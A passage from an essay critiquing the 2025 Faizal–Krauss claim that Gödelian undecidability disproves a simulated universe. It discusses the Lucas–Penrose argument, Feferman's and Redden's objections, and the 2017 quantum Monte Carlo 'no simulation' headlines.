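Faizal and colleagues reason that smooth spacetime may emerge from a process like thermalization, the approach to thermal equilibrium. No algorithm can always tell whether a system reaches equilibrium, so they infer that the emergence of spacetime must involve steps beyond algorithmic control. By the same reasoning, patterns in Conway's Game of Life could not settle down by following the game's rule, since no algorithm can always tell whether a pattern will settle down. Yet the R pentomino does settle down by following the rule at every step.

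Other examples are related to quantum gravity only by analogy. The phase diagrams of certain artificial models of magnets encode uncomputable problems, and loop quantum gravity, a candidate theory of quantum gravity, is mathematically related to models of that kind. But a problem that is undecidable for a large family of models can be easy for a particular one, so the relationship alone doesn't prove that loop quantum gravity has undecidable problems.

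### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The idea that something in nature can reach truths beyond formal proof comes from an argument about human minds. Lucas published it in 1961, and Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline:

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain mathematician can come to know.
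2. The mathematician can see that F is sound, and therefore that it is consistent.
3. So the mathematician knows that F's Gödel sentence G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so F does not, after all, prove everything the mathematician can know.

Since F could be any system, the argument concludes that no machine can match the mathematician.

The standard reply disputes step 2. F itself can prove "if F is consistent, then G", provided it contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q. To conclude G, which F cannot prove, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. We have good reasons to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But a system that matched everything a person could ever prove might be immensely complicated. The mathematician might not recognize it as a description of their own reasoning, or might have no way to find out whether it is consistent. In that case they would know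 only the conditional statement, which F also proves.

Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, quotes Penrose's more careful conclusion that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. Mathematicians could still be using an algorithm that they cannot know is sound. Feferman thought it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that opinion.

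Feferman also found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, though he did not think they were fatal. One of them shows how much depends on step 2. Penrose wrote that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, this system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Its Gödel sentence implies that the system is consistent, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is, which contradicts the false axiom. If a reasoner believed these axioms and followed Lucas and Penrose's advice, their false but consistent beliefs would become inconsistent.

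Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to equations, but his theorem does not settle which. In an introduction to the published lecture, the logician George Boolos doubted that even this follows directly from the theorem, because it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine.

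Faizal and colleagues treat the Lucas–Penrose argument as having shown that non-algorithmic understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof. In an earlier paper, *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024), Faizal, Shabir and Khan apply the argument directly to physics. They claim that a human mind can recognize that the Gödel sentence of a theory of everything is true, and that the same sort of understanding in a "Platonic realm" would produce the complete theory.

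### From the mind to the world

In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) praised the 2025 paper but worried that readers would think that only people have non-algorithmic understanding. Khan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on Tarski's theorem, suggested describing such understanding as a "consciousness-like" feature of nature itself.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) largely agreed in a published reply to Khan. They say they generalize the Lucas–Penrose idea "from mind to world", and that Gödelian truths are "actualized" in nature just as solutions of Einstein's equations are. They describe the usual objection to that idea as the possibility that human reasoning is inconsistent, and they think their version avoids it because reality cannot be inconsistent.

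The generalization loses the step that made the original argument interesting, in which Lucas and Penrose's mathematician outdoes F by coming to *know* that G is true. G can be true without the universe knowing or proving it. An ordinary computation is enough to make a statement of this kind true. If ZFC is consistent, the Life pattern that searches it for a contradiction leaves its marked cell dark at every generation, which makes "the marked cell never lights up" true. Conway's rule produces this result without any non-algorithmic help.

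According to Faizal and colleagues, either the sound theory that fully captures reality includes non-algorithmic structures, or reality is inconsistent. If "non-algorithmic structures" means a set of truths that no algorithm can list, Life has that too, and it is still computable. If it means a process that no algorithm can carry out, they omit a third possibility, a world that runs on a computable rule and whose complete set of truths is consistent but unlistable. The reply does not discuss this possibility or Redden's objection that carrying out a process is different from proving things about it.

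### What would rescue the conclusion

Redden calls limits on proof "epistemic" and limits on what a system can do "ontological", and accuses Faizal and colleagues of inferring the second from the first. Several other replies make the same point. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* argues that limits on decision procedures do not imply limits on execution. On Physics Forums, a contributor called Demystifier observed that a simulation runs one starting state for a finite time, so it does not have to prove theorems about all starting states and unlimited times, which are the theorems that need the phrases "for every" and "there is". *Timeless Projection and Counterspace* adds that a simulation could approximate what observers measure without computing every truth about the deepest layer of physics.

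These replies refute the inference, but they do not establish that the universe is computable. Redden comes close to claiming that it is by saying that nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". The physical version of that thesis is what is in dispute, so it cannot be the reason.

We could conclude that we are not in a simulation, at least not one run on a Turing machine, if some physical process depended on the solution to an uncomputable problem. A lamp that is on at time *n* exactly when program *n* halts would be such a process. The argument would not need Gödel's theorem, because no program could reproduce the lamp's behaviour.

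Faizal and colleagues mention two processes that they regard as non-algorithmic. One is the collapse of a quantum state, which Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi have each connected with gravity. In Diósi's model the collapse is random, with probabilities that a computer can calculate, so a computer with a source of random digits could reproduce its statistics. Collapse would support their argument only if its outcomes carried information about an undecidable problem or its probabilities were uncomputable. Penrose suspects that collapse involves something uncomputable, but no experiment has found it.

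The other is the physicist Igor Novikov's self-consistency principle. In a spacetime that allowed travel into one's own past, only histories without contradictions would occur. A traveller could not, for example, prevent their own departure. This condition applies to a whole history rather than to the next step, but that doesn't make it uncomputable. If a world had only finitely many possible histories, a program could check them all and discard the contradictory ones.

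### The refutation of 2017

Popular articles had reported once before that physicists had proved we are not living in a simulation. The articles were about a 2017 paper by Zohar Ringel of the Hebrew University and Dmitry Kovrizhin of Oxford on quantum Monte Carlo, a method for studying quantum systems on ordinary computers. The method uses random sampling, so it needs probabilities, but for some systems the calculation produces negative numbers instead. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that for certain systems, some related to the fractional quantum Hall effect, no local change in the system's description removes the negative numbers. They did not mention living in a simulation.

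Aaronson, in *Because you asked*, listed four gaps between the paper and the headlines, any one of which would be fatal:

- The paper concerns one family of algorithms, and other algorithms might work.
- Most computer scientists believe that ordinary computers cannot simulate every quantum system efficiently, but nobody had proved it, and a proof would require a major breakthrough.
- Even with a proof, the universe could be running on a quantum computer.
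- Even without a quantum computer, a simulator could spend a trillion years on each second of our time, and we would not notice.

The 2017 result was about how long a calculation takes, whereas the 2025 argument is about what a theory can prove. In 2017 journalists added the mistaken claim about simulation, but in 2025 it was in the paper's own abstract. The older claim still circulates. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, credits Ringel and Kovrizhin with showing that a quantum Hall effect would be exponentially difficult to simulate, and suggests that this could count as evidence against a classical simulation.

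Computational difficulty could matter for the narrower hypothesis that our descendants are simulating their ancestors. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that these descendants would be in a universe with our physics, where an exponentially long calculation may be out of reach. Aaronson answered that they might simulate quantum mechanics only roughly and only where somebody was looking. Large working quantum computers would be evidence against such a shortcut on classical machines, but not against a simulation on a quantum computer.

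Another reader responded to the 2025 argument by suggesting that even if our physics turned out to be uncomputable, our simulators' universe might have uncomputable physics too. Aaronson took a similar view, but a third reader objected that "computer" and "simulation" would then lose their usual meanings. The world with the halting lamp cannot be a simulation if simulations have to run on a Turing machine. But if any outside mechanism that makes the lamp obey its law counts as a simulation, no discovery about our own physics could rule one out.
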